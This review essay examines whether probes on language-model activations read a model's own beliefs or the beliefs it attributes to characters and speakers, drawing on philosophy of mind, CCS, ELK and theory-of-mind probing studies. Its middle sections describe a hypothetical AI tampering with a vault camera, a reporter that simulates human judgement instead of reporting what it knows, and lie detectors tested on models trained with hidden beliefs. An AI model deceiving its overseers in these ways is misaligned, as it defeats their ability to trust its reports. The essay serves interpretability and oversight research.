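Linguists have a related dispute about whether belief is special. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes Gilles Fauconnier's theory, in which phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "Anna believes" each open a *mental space*, a partial scene in which a flower can have a different colour while remaining linked to the real flower. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats these phrases separately because different conclusions follow from them. Suppose Anna's cup is the one her aunt once owned, though Anna doesn't know this. If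 the cup was blue yesterday, then her aunt's old cup was blue yesterday. But if Anna believes her cup is blue, it doesn't follow that she believes her aunt's old cup is blue. The two approaches need not conflict, since a mind could use one mechanism to keep all these scenes apart and still apply different rules of inference to each kind.

### Beliefs that come with a source

The theories so far describe contents that the thinker doesn't believe. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, asks what makes a content a belief. He concludes that a mind must have a store, which he calls a data-base, whose contents it uses freely as premises when it draws conclusions and decides what to do, and that a content is a belief because it is in this store. A tag meaning "I believe this" couldn't make a content a belief. Suppose Mary's mind contains the sentence "I believe that the Earth is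 round". She could entertain that sentence as a fantasy, or doubt it. For it to amount to a belief that the Earth is round, she would have to believe the sentence, which would take another tag, and so on without end.

Mary's data-base may also contain "Peter believes that the Earth is flat". The words "Peter believes that" keep "the Earth is flat" separate from her own beliefs. She can temporarily remove those words and combine the claim with her own knowledge that flat things are not spherical, but she must then put the conclusion that the Earth is not spherical back under "Peter believes that". Sperber's rule is therefore the same as Leslie's.

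But for Sperber, a content can be inside such a frame and still be one's own belief. Suppose you believe that a railway employee, who can be trusted on such matters, said the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45. The time is inside a "said that", but because the frame also includes the employee's trustworthiness, you're willing to assert the time and act on it. Sperber calls this a *reflective* belief, in contrast to the *intuitive* beliefs that are in the data-base without a frame. People often drop the frame later, so that after a few months you may remember the time but not the employee.

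Sperber argues that people can't always drop the attribution when they accept a claim from someone else. In his example, young Lisa thinks "Sun" is the name of one thing, and her teacher says there are millions of suns in the universe. She trusts him, will repeat the sentence, and can draw some conclusions from it, such as that there are many suns. But because she doesn't yet have a general concept of a sun, she can't store the claim as a plain fact, only as something her teacher said that must be true.

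### What makes a belief one's own

The theories suggest a criterion of ownership. A content is a system's own belief when it is unmarked and free to guide inference and action. Attributed contents carry a mark, and any conclusions from them stay under the same mark. If [Anna: p] stands for the content p marked as Anna's, and the system itself believes that if p then q, the rules are:

p → q

[Anna: p] → [Anna: q], but not q

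Suppose a blue saucer is next to the cup, where Anna left it. The reader can infer that she expects the cup and saucer to match, but not that they do. The second rule uses the reader's own knowledge of colours to infer what Anna believes. Information therefore flows mainly from the system's own beliefs into its reasoning about others, unless something blocks it.

Pretence also leads to action, as when a child talks into a banana as if it were a telephone. Nichols and Stich explain such behaviour by a real desire to act like someone with a telephone and a real belief about what such a person would do. The pretended content affects action only through that desire and belief. They asked adults to pretend that they were home alone at night and had heard a noise in the basement. One student pretended to call 911 but made sure that no call went through. Her belief that there was no emergency limited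 what she did. A model that answers "blue" while speaking as Anna might be doing the same. If so, its own belief would show in the limits on its performance rather than in the answers it gives as Anna.

Reflective beliefs are an exception to the criterion that your own beliefs are unmarked. Your belief about the time of the Oxford train is marked with a source, the employee, but it is still your own because you have an unmarked belief that the employee is reliable. So the criterion picks out the basic kind of belief, on which reflective beliefs depend.

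A truth direction like the one Marks and Tegmark found looks like a tag, and if Sperber is right, tagging a content does not make it a belief. The direction might represent the network's assessment of whether a sentence in its input is true. That assessment would count as part of a belief only if the rest of the network relied on it freely. The network's most basic beliefs might have no tag for a probe to find. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* describes people's intuitive beliefs as feeling like "plain knowledge of fact". When we see a red cup, we think about the cup without also thinking that we believe it is red.

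### What to expect from a system built this way

If a network keeps beliefs apart in this way, it should represent the contents of its own beliefs and those it attributes to others in the same format. Leslie argues that a shared format is economical because a child can use what she knows about real telephones when she pretends, whereas with a separate code she would have to learn everything about telephones twice. *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective* adds that when thoughts are built by combining parts, like sentences, a system for representing them must be at least as rich as the system in which they occur. The simplest way to get a rich enough system is to reuse the one in which the thoughts occur. A network should then represent "blue" in much the same way whether it is Anna's belief or a fact, and a colour probe trained only on facts should also be able to read the colour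 in her belief.

There should also be a separate marker of whose content it is. An interchange intervention could test for this. The base is Anna's story with the question "What colour does Anna think the cup is?", and the answer is blue. The source is a similar story about a yellow cup that somebody paints green, with a question about its real colour. If researchers copy only the marker from the source to the base, the answer should change from blue to red. If it changes to green, they have copied a colour as well. Steele and colleagues report this kind of division in three open models with about three billion weights each, where a slot holds a value and a router selects which value to read.

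Reality should be the default, so the answer to a question that names no standpoint should be red. If researchers erase the standpoint from a question about Anna, the answer should drift towards red as well. If they erase the mark on the stored content rather than the standpoint in the question, "blue" would become an ordinary fact, and the network would have two unmarked colours for one cup. A network might instead treat reality as one labelled space among many. Damaging the label for reality should then harm its answers about the facts as much as damaging Anna's label harms its answers about her. That result would be evidence against unmarked beliefs, even if the network answered every question correctly before the damage.

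Such a system should sometimes make leakage errors. In one kind, its own knowledge gets into the beliefs it attributes to someone else. Leslie cites an experiment in which three-year-olds looked into a packet of Smarties, a British sweet, and found a pencil. When asked what a friend would think was in the packet, nearly half said a pencil. Most of them could still report that they had expected Smarties themselves, so Leslie concludes that three-year-olds can represent false beliefs but have trouble working out how people come to have them. A later study by Gopnik and Slaughter, which Nichols and Stich describe, makes this conclusion less certain, because all its three-year-olds remembered what they had pretended but most could not say what they had falsely believed. On either account, children's own knowledge interferes with the beliefs they attribute to others or to their past selves.

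The table about Anna's kitchen suggests that such leaks should be most common for facts that don't contradict her beliefs. The colour of the cup contradicts her belief, which is a reason not to attribute it to her, but the brush in the sink contradicts nothing she believes. A model that correctly outputs that Anna thinks the cup is blue may still output that she expects to find a red brush. A system without any marks would also make this kind of error, but it would get Anna's view of the cup wrong every time too. Tests for leakage therefore need items on which the system usually succeeds.

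Leakage can also go the other way, when a content loses its mark and becomes the system's own belief. A person may forget that a story about a neighbour was only gossip and later repeat it as fact. This kind of leak does more damage, because the system can use an unmarked content in any inference. People presumably evolved better protection against it. We can't assume the same of a language model, because pretraining penalises either error only when it leads to a wrong prediction of the next word.

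### The narrator's view

The criterion might pick out the wrong owner in a network trained on text. A child sees bananas and telephones and gets many unmarked beliefs that way. A network trained on text meets almost every content as something that somebody wrote. It never saw Anna's brother with his brush, and has only a narrator's word for the painting. A human reader deals with this by putting an outer mark on the whole story:

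[story: the cup is red]

[story: [Anna: the cup is blue]]

While reading, people mostly ignore the outer mark, but they don't act on the story's claims afterwards, for example by looking for its kitchen. A network may have no outer mark. "The cup is red" would then be unmarked and free to guide its predictions, but only because the network never had to label the narrator's claims. Similarly, an office with a single client doesn't need to write the client's name on its files, but the client's claims are still not the staff's opinions. Such a network could have a common format, markers for characters, a default and both kinds of leakage, even if the default was the narrator's view rather than its own. People who see the network as a simulator of speakers would expect this.

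Human beliefs rest largely on testimony too. Few people have checked that Paris is the capital of France, and everyone learns their date of birth from others. Sperber says that communication can serve as experience by proxy. You believe that sparrows are birds, but you probably can't remember whether you worked it out from a bird somebody showed you or heard it as a general fact. If what people are told could never become their own belief, they would have very few beliefs. On the criterion, whether a belief is the system's own depends on what the system does with it now, not on where it came from.

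This answers the part of the objection about origins, but it doesn't show that a network's default is its own view. People are selective about which sources they stop labelling. In Cosmides and Tooby's example, a hunter whose father has been right about the poison several times must decide whether to trust the rest of what his father says. The hunter can also test the poison by shooting a gazelle. Pretraining compares sentences only with other sentences, but this still provides some check because authors make different mistakes. A claim that helps predict what many independent writers say is more likely to be true than one that helps predict a single pamphlet.

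One way to test whether a network represents its own view by default is to give it a text whose narrator is wrong, such as a medical treatise from 1800 that recommends bleeding for fever. If it does, its representation of the treatise's claims should include a marker that attributes them to someone else.

Another test uses the rule that claims marked as one speaker's stay marked, so they can't be combined with another speaker's claims. Suppose the brother, who doesn't know which cup is Anna's, writes that he has painted every cup on the table red. A neighbour, who hasn't heard about the painting, writes that Anna's cup was on the table all day. As long as each claim stays attributed to its writer, nothing follows about the colour of Anna's cup. If a network that has read both notes treats her cup as red without being asked to compare them, it must have dropped the marks, and it now holds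 something that neither writer said or believed. One could still attribute the conclusion to an imagined narrator who has read both notes. But that narrator would have read exactly what the network has read, so it's hard to see how the narrator's view would differ from the network's own.

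## Why an accurate probe does not show whose belief it reads

If a speaker is usually right, a probe that reads the speaker's opinion scores almost as well as one that reads the facts. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two a probe reads, and testing it on more items of the same kind won't show this either. This identification problem is smaller when the speaker is wrong more often.

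Take an invented guidebook writer who has given a view on 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true. The writer is right about 950, and the 50 mistakes fall equally on true and false statements. A network has processed the guidebook, and researchers score three possible probes against the facts:

| What the probe reads | All 1,000 statements | The 950 the writer gets right | The 50 the writer gets wrong |
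|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The writer's opinion, without error | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| The facts, with 5% random errors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The probe for the writer's opinion and the noisy probe for the facts have the same overall accuracy. On the 950 statements where the writer is right, the probe for the writer's opinion looks better. Only the 50 conflict cases reveal which probe tracks the facts, since the noisy probe gets 47 or 48 of them right and the other gets none. A random sample of 20 statements has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no conflict cases. A test set of settled claims, on which everyone agrees, contains none by design.

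Even with all 50 conflict cases in the training data and every label correct, a probe can end up reading the writer's opinion. Suppose the network has one activation for the fact, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Another activation is m if the writer accepts the statement and −m if the writer rejects it. True statements average (1, 0.9m), because the writer accepts 95% of them and rejects 5%, and false statements average (−1, −0.9m). The difference in means, and its total for a true statement that the writer rejects, are

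θ = (2, 1.8m)

θ · (1, −m) = 2 − 1.8m²

Once m is above about 1.05, the total is negative and the probe labels this true statement false. So if the network encodes the writer's opinion 6% more strongly than the fact, the probe is wrong on every conflict case and still scores 95% overall. Logistic regression does better, since the first activation alone is enough to classify all 1,000 statements correctly. But without conflict cases in the training data, logistic regression converges to the direction (1, m), and it then labels conflict cases according to the writer's opinion whenever m is above 1.

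### A translator and a simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem for a more capable system. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast the video correctly in a tampering case, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that somebody will tamper with the camera. To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to label, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

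Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. As long as the people who label the answers are right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when a plan fools people, and then nobody can supply the correct labels. Any labelling mistake favours the simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes. Similarly, if the guidebook's writer supplied the labels, the probe for the writer's opinion would score 100% and a perfect probe for the facts would score 95%.

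The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers favouring the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's internal state. This should put a simple simulator at a disadvantage, since it ignores everything a person couldn't see. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without revealing the tampering.

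A linear probe is much weaker than the reporter Christiano and colleagues imagine. It only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't compute what a person would think and can read a simulated opinion only if the network has already computed one. A language model probably has, because it is trained to predict what people write, so this limit gives little protection against reading a person's opinion instead of the network's own.

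### A search without labels

If human labels are the problem, researchers could try a method that doesn't use them, such as *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a network are likely to share this structure.

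CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The network processes both. Researchers then rescale the activations separately for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, which removes most of the trace of the last word. Finally, they fit a linear probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

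L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has no loss. Researchers then average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and take anything above 0.5 as "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they choose the end that puts accuracy above 50%.

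Farquhar and colleagues proved that this loss can't single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, with the value 1 or 0 for each. It might be whether the guidebook writer would answer yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

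The confidence loss is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

A second theorem covers real probes, which give probabilities between 0 and 1. You can reverse any probe's answer to a question by subtracting both of its probabilities from 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula gives a lower loss for outputs near 0 than for outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias by using the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.1 before and after the change. With this correction, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

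The theorems don't determine which of these probes CCS will find. A linear probe can't express most of them, and computing whether a question has an even number of letters wouldn't help the network predict text. Computing what the writer thinks would help, so CCS could plausibly find the writer's opinion instead of the network's own belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe can have a low loss and still be useless. They applied CCS to the 30-billion-weight LLaMA model, pairing plain statements with their negations. Their linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but an accuracy of only 53% to 56%, where 50% is the lowest accuracy CCS can have. Some slightly more complex probes learned to detect which sentence of a pair contained the negation, despite the rescaling. Probes trained on labels had also failed on negated sentences, so training without labels did not solve that problem.

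### Alice's opinions

To find out what CCS picks up in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a character named Alice to their prompts. They tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5, a smaller Google model, one of which was trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with two simpler methods that also use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, and the other method sorts those differences into two clusters.

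In one experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and ends with "I think it is" and a label. Alice's opinion therefore conflicts with the review's actual sentiment about half the time. In Chinchilla, all the methods trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the plain T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 needed several.

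Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not be reading Alice's belief. Her opinion and the label are each either "positive" or "negative", so a probe that detects whether the two words match would give the same results. Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by that word, even though it doesn't express anyone's belief.

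In the experiment with an implied opinion, Alice names the topics of short texts. In the examples, she is right except when the topic is a company. According to the prompt, she avoids the word "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The last text is given without her answer. When it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they still did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic, and so did the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

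The wording is also a problem because the final sentence has the form 'Alice says "Choice 1"', which is true if Alice would say Choice 1. A probe that follows Alice might therefore be detecting whether that sentence is true, while Farquhar and colleagues score it against the topic of the text. The experiments with stated and implied opinions both show that CCS can miss what the researcher wants, but neither establishes that it found a character's belief.

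CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if they were independent, even though PCA doesn't use consistency. So the consistency requirement, which was supposed to pick out truth, seems to have little effect on what CCS finds. Logistic regression with correct labels did well in all the experiments, which suggests that the activations still contained the information about the reviews and topics. But Farquhar and colleagues report only its accuracy on the training data, which tends to overstate accuracy on new data.

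### Features more prominent than truth

Real film reviews don't end with "Banana", so a critic could argue that the probes would do better on more natural data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat more realistic data and a wider range of methods. It tested probes trained without labels, several ways of prompting the model, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then tested on harder material. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

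For school mathematics problems, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution and added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the activations than the punctuation, where prominence is what m represented in the guidebook example. They infer this from the results and did not measure prominence separately.

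The professor's answer is also evidence about the correct answer. A model that is unsure of the arithmetic has some reason to believe a professor, so even a probe that read the network's own belief perfectly might shift towards the professor's answer. This explanation works less well for Alice, because it is usually obvious from the text whether a review is positive.

Political claims gave a clearer result. Canavan and colleagues used public statements labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, with the two labels unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the verdicts from every method except groups of PCA probes matched political leaning better than correctness. The probe trained on number comparisons made this error too, so correct labels on easy material did not prevent it. A model of this size may lack the knowledge to judge many of the statements,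 but that alone should produce guesses unrelated to political leaning.

They also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A probe for the facts should give the political claims middling scores. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, every method without correct labels for the task scored the political claims about as confidently as the mathematics. A probe that read some speaker's opinion would produce these scores, but so would a probe that read political leaning directly.

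Another test involved ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them without labels scored above 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. Cases where a reliable speaker contradicts the facts are similarly rare. In real use, without correct labels, researchers might not notice that a probe had failed on these cases.

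### How earlier sentences change a reading

A probe's reading of a sentence also depends on what comes before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using open models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They avoided texts about particular people so that no character's belief would interfere. One item starts with the question of whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The text then labels the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" correct or incorrect, and finally labels one of the two answers correct or incorrect.

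The network could accept the text's label for the earlier statement, so that the statement stops supporting "December" when the text labels it incorrect. Or it could ignore the label and rely on what it has learned about New York. A logistic probe on Llama-2-7B gave answers that follow from such statements an average of 0.78 when the text labelled the statements correct and 0.59 when it labelled them incorrect. If the network had relied only on its own knowledge, the two averages should have been about equal. In another open model, OLMo-7B, the later layers of the version trained on instructions followed the text's assertions more closely than those of the version it was compared with.

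Even if a probe's reading ignores the text's verdict, that is not enough to show that the network has a view of its own. Schouten and colleagues also used descriptions of pictures that the models couldn't see. For conclusions that follow from a description, one probe averaged 0.90 when the text called the description correct and 0.81 when the text called it incorrect. The network had no picture to judge by, so the reading most likely gave too little weight to the word "incorrect".

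An unrelated statement also changed the logistic probe's reading on science questions, by about 90% as much as a relevant one. This fell to less than 60% for probes whose training texts included earlier statements. So if a probe's reading changes after Anna's story, her belief may not be the cause, because adding almost any sentences might have changed it.

### A procedure that can tell the readings apart

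A better test starts by crossing the fact with each speaker's belief. For a claim such as "The cup is blue", researchers can toss one coin for the fact, another for what Anna believes and a third for what the user claims, then write a story to match. Over many stories, a probe for any one of these standpoints is at chance on the other two:

| What the probe reads | Scored by the facts | Scored by Anna's belief | Scored by the user's claim |
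|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Anna's belief | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The user's claim | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Whatever two of the three agree on | 75% | 75% | 75% |

This rules out the possibility that the probe follows Anna or the user, and also shows if it blends the standpoints. The story has to make the fact clear, for instance by describing the painting. Otherwise the network may treat what a speaker says as evidence, as it might with the professor.

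According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns hoped that a network would contain only a few features resembling truth, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, including features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Researchers can easily add invented speakers to the test by tossing a separate coin to set each one's beliefs. The Assistant is harder to add, because its beliefs can't be set this way. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. Their data can therefore separate the facts from a flat-earther's beliefs, but not from the Assistant's.

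Next, the researchers should vary who speaks and how the text conveys the belief. This rules out word matching, which may explain the results with Alice. They can describe what Anna saw before she left instead of writing "Anna thinks the cup is blue". They can also use the same words without attributing the belief to her, as in "Anna no longer thinks the cup is blue". Von Klinski and colleagues separate a belief from the instruction to express it. One of their prompts tells the model to adopt a persona, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so.

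A probe should be tested on speakers and topics that are absent from its training data. For example, a probe might learn to reverse its verdict whenever a text is about a company. It would seem to read the beliefs of the anti-capitalist Alice perfectly, but it would fail on a new character who is always wrong about animals. A random split of the items wouldn't reveal this, because Alice and companies would appear in both the training and test data. Testing on new topics also excludes a probe that has learned a separate rule for each topic.

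The reason a model's statement departs from its belief should also differ between training and test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion weights. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four kinds of detector worked better on more capable models. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. The best detector on these models was a model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

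If every false answer comes from a conspiracy theorist and every true one from a helpful assistant, a probe can tell them apart by detecting the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt. To check that a probe isn't tracking likelihood, they show the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely than a right one. To check that it isn't tracking obedience, they ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compare "[11]" with "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format. All eight existing probes they tested failed at least one of the tests for likelihood, persona belief and obedience.

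Their own new probe passed all three tests. It was trained on elementary facts with added answers that conflict with an instruction, so its success on the obedience test is less surprising than its success on the other two. For tests that use stories, Schouten and colleagues' results suggest another control, which is to replace the story with an irrelevant one of the same length.

The last step is to intervene on the activations, because a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of earlier statements along the directions their probes had found. The probe readings for answers that followed from those statements fell by up to about ten percentage points. The directions therefore have some effect on the network's inferences, but a direction that represented what the text has established would have the same effect as one that represented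 the network's own belief.

To find out whose belief a direction carries, researchers have to ask the model three questions after the change: what colour the cup really is, what colour Anna believes it is, and what colour the user said it is. Under the standard of ownership, a direction for the facts should change only the first answer, and a direction for Anna's belief only the second. If the model starts to answer "no" to both "Is the cup red?" and "Is the cup blue?", the researchers have probably found a direction for saying no.

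## Evidence that models represent characters' beliefs apart from the facts

Zhu and colleagues were the first to show directly that a network's activations can encode both the facts of a story and a character's mistaken belief about them. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and took their stories from BigToM, a collection that Gandhi and colleagues generated from templates. Each story has two versions, which differ only in whether the main character notices a change.

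### Noor and the oat milk

In one story, a customer asks Noor, a barista, for a cappuccino with oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and then a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this in one version and misses it in the other. After each version, Zhu and colleagues added a sentence about the pitcher and gave it two labels. The *protagonist* label depends on what Noor believes, and the *oracle* label depends on what an onlooker who knows the whole story would believe.

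| Does Noor see the swap? | Sentence | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | false |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | true |

They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained one logistic probe per head for each label. Probes on many heads predicted the oracle label accurately, especially in the middle layers. Most probes for the protagonist label did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on stories held out from training. Some heads carried information about both labels, so a single probe could sort the sentences into all four rows of the table.

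A little algebra explains why the protagonist label is harder. Let n be 1 if the sentence names the new milk and −1 if it names the old one, and let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. With 1 for true and −1 for false,

oracle label = n

protagonist label = n · s

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a head's activations. If a head represented n and s separately, no linear probe could get more than three of the four rows right, and logistic regression would score 50%, which is roughly what it scored on most heads. A score above 80% therefore suggests that the network has already combined what happened with what Noor saw.

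But the combination may not represent a belief. In these stories, s is also the difference between "sees" and "does not see", so a network might just reverse its classification of a sentence that contains "not". Results from another task that Zhu and colleagues tried are evidence against this explanation. In that task, the story gives Noor's next action, and the model must infer from it what she saw and what she believes. The heads that did well on the first task tended to do well on this one too, with similar directions.

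### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the model's answers about the character's belief. They steered the heads whose probes were most accurate, scaling each shift to how much the head's activations normally vary along the chosen direction. The "joint" direction comes from the four-way probe and points towards sentences that the protagonist believes but that are false. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

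| Model and direction | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the protagonist" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, away from "true for the oracle" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 7B, no steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
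| DeepSeek 7B, joint | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered questions about a mistaken character as if the character knew the facts. Steering along the joint direction doubled its accuracy on these questions, from 0.33 to 0.66, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.85 on questions where the character had seen the change. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of that drop to replies that chose neither option.

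The last column matters most, because a model could do better on mistaken characters just by answering as if the swap had not happened. It would then give the same answer whether or not Noor saw the swap, and be right in exactly one version of each story. In Mistral, the share of stories with exactly one correct answer fell from 0.95 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.66 to 0.35, so steering made its answers depend more on what the character saw. In DeepSeek, the same share rose from 0.46 to 0.61. DeepSeek became much more accurate on mistaken characters but hardly better at telling the two versions apart. The causal evidence that these directions carry a character's belief is therefore good for Mistral and weak for DeepSeek.

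### Larger models and altered prompts

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on twelve open models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They probed the main vector that passes from layer to layer instead of single heads. Probes for the oracle label approached 100% accuracy within the first layers of most models and reached 95% even in the smallest, Pythia-70M.

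Probes could read the protagonist label only from the middle layers, and their accuracy depended on the model. It was about 80% for Llama-2-13B but about 60% for Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is probably because Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as much text. Post-training as a chatbot raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter one. Zhu and colleagues had studied only small chat models, so they couldn't have seen either effect.

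Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the prompt in ways that should not affect what the character believes. Adding ten random tokens before the test sentence, or a second sentence from another story, lowered the accuracy of the protagonist probes. So did specifying that the sentence was about the end of the story, which should have helped, since "The pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start of either version. Only stating Noor's first belief explicitly raised the probes' accuracy. The oracle probes stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. So a network may well contain a usable record of what Noor believes that becomes harder to read when the prompt changes in these ways, while its record of what the pitcher contains stays readable.

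To check that their probes were not picking up accidental patterns, they trained others on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the test stories are new to the probe, nothing in them can predict a shuffled label, and any probe would perform at chance. The original probes could still be relying on a cue in the wording that goes with the real labels.

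Their steering worked better than that of Zhu and colleagues. They added the difference between the model's mean activations on correct and incorrect statements of a character's belief. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%, and from 31% to 87% when it had to infer the belief from an action. They interpret the added vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Nobody is mistaken in those stories, so the vector may partly represent correctness in general.

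Similar probes work on models that take video. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made short films of two agents in a grid of three rooms, where an agent that has closed a door can't see what happens behind it. Probes on attention heads from the middle layers onwards could separate correct from incorrect accounts of what an agent believes. The films came with written descriptions, so it is unclear how much the models got from the pictures.

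### Characters whose ignorance spreads

During training, models also generally learn to report facts before false beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested open models at successive points in training. They used passages in which one person puts an object somewhere and another moves it, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new places. The models generally learned to report where the object was, and who had moved it, before they could report a false belief.

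The best of these models, Olmo2 13B, scored above chance on false beliefs after the main stage of pretraining only if the last sentence mentioned the belief, as in "Dave thinks the book is in the". With "Dave looks for the book in the", it scored below chance, though post-training improved this. The word "thinks" also made it more likely to give the book's old location when Dave had watched the move. Some of its success on false beliefs must therefore have come from a tendency to associate "thinks" with outdated information.

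Rivière and colleagues then asked about the character who had moved the object, who always knows where it is. Olmo2 13B was more likely to name the old place for this character if the other character had missed the move. This suggests that the network had recorded that somebody was mistaken without firmly recording who. Theories of pretence lead us to expect a different error, in which a system's own knowledge affects the beliefs it attributes to others.

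In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks can represent several agents separately under ideal conditions. They trained small networks to predict sequences produced by two simple automata that react to each other. Each automaton has a hidden state, and a perfect predictor tracks the probability of every state the automaton might be in. Storing these probabilities separately for each automaton takes much less space than storing them in one joint table. For ten automata with three states each, whose states are independent given the sequence so far, a joint table would need 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while separate tables would need 10 × 2 = 20.

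The trained networks used the economical arrangement. Linear probes recovered the probabilities for each automaton almost perfectly from separate parts of the activations. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part for one automaton with values from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what it should be after the change. This did not work for every pair of automata they tried.

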